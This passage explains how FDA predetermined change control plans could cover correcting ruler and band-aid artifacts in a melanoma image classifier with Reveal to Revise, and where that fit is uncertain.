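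A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device, and the FDA reviews them together. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer can later make the updates listed in the plan without a new submission if it follows the plan's steps for matters such as data, training, testing and labeling. The FDA does not give general permission to retrain, so the manufacturer has to specify in advance what it will change and how.

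FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for the plan. The right-hand column shows how a team might fill them in when correcting a ruler artifact.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for a melanoma classifier |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Fine-tune named layers with RR-ClArC if inserted rulers raise the false alarm rate above a set limit |
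| Methods for developing, validating and implementing them | Image sources, who labels rulers, range of penalties, ruler designs reserved for the final test, minimum accuracy for each class, release procedure |
| Assessment of their impact | Expected drop in false alarms, possible harm to melanoma detection, effects on other artifacts |

The recommendations cover the three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance, which relies on similarity to an existing device; De Novo classification, for new types of device; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. They are not legally binding, as the FDA also stated in its 2024 version.

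Reveal to Revise fits this system imperfectly, because its search is meant to find artifacts that nobody expected. A team can plan corrections for known artifacts such as rulers, but not for ones it hasn't discovered yet. It might propose a plan for a whole category, such as "objects outside the lesion", with the same tests and limits for every artifact in it. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a broad description.

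The legal definition creates a second difficulty. In slides on AI-enabled devices, the FDA says these plans cover changes to a device that "remains safe and effective without any change". If an audit shows that a classifier misses melanomas beside band-aids, the device may no longer meet that condition. The correction would then be a repair to an unsafe device instead of a planned improvement, and the plan might not cover it. The team should therefore involve a regulatory specialist as soon as the insertion test shows a serious error.

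The rules may soon become more detailed. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). An international forum of medical device regulators has also published guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, aiming to make national rules more consistent, according to the insurer Medmarc (*IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026).

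For a new device, the simplest approach is to complete as many rounds as possible before the first submission. The FDA then reviews the corrected model as the original device, and the plan only has to cover problems that appear later.
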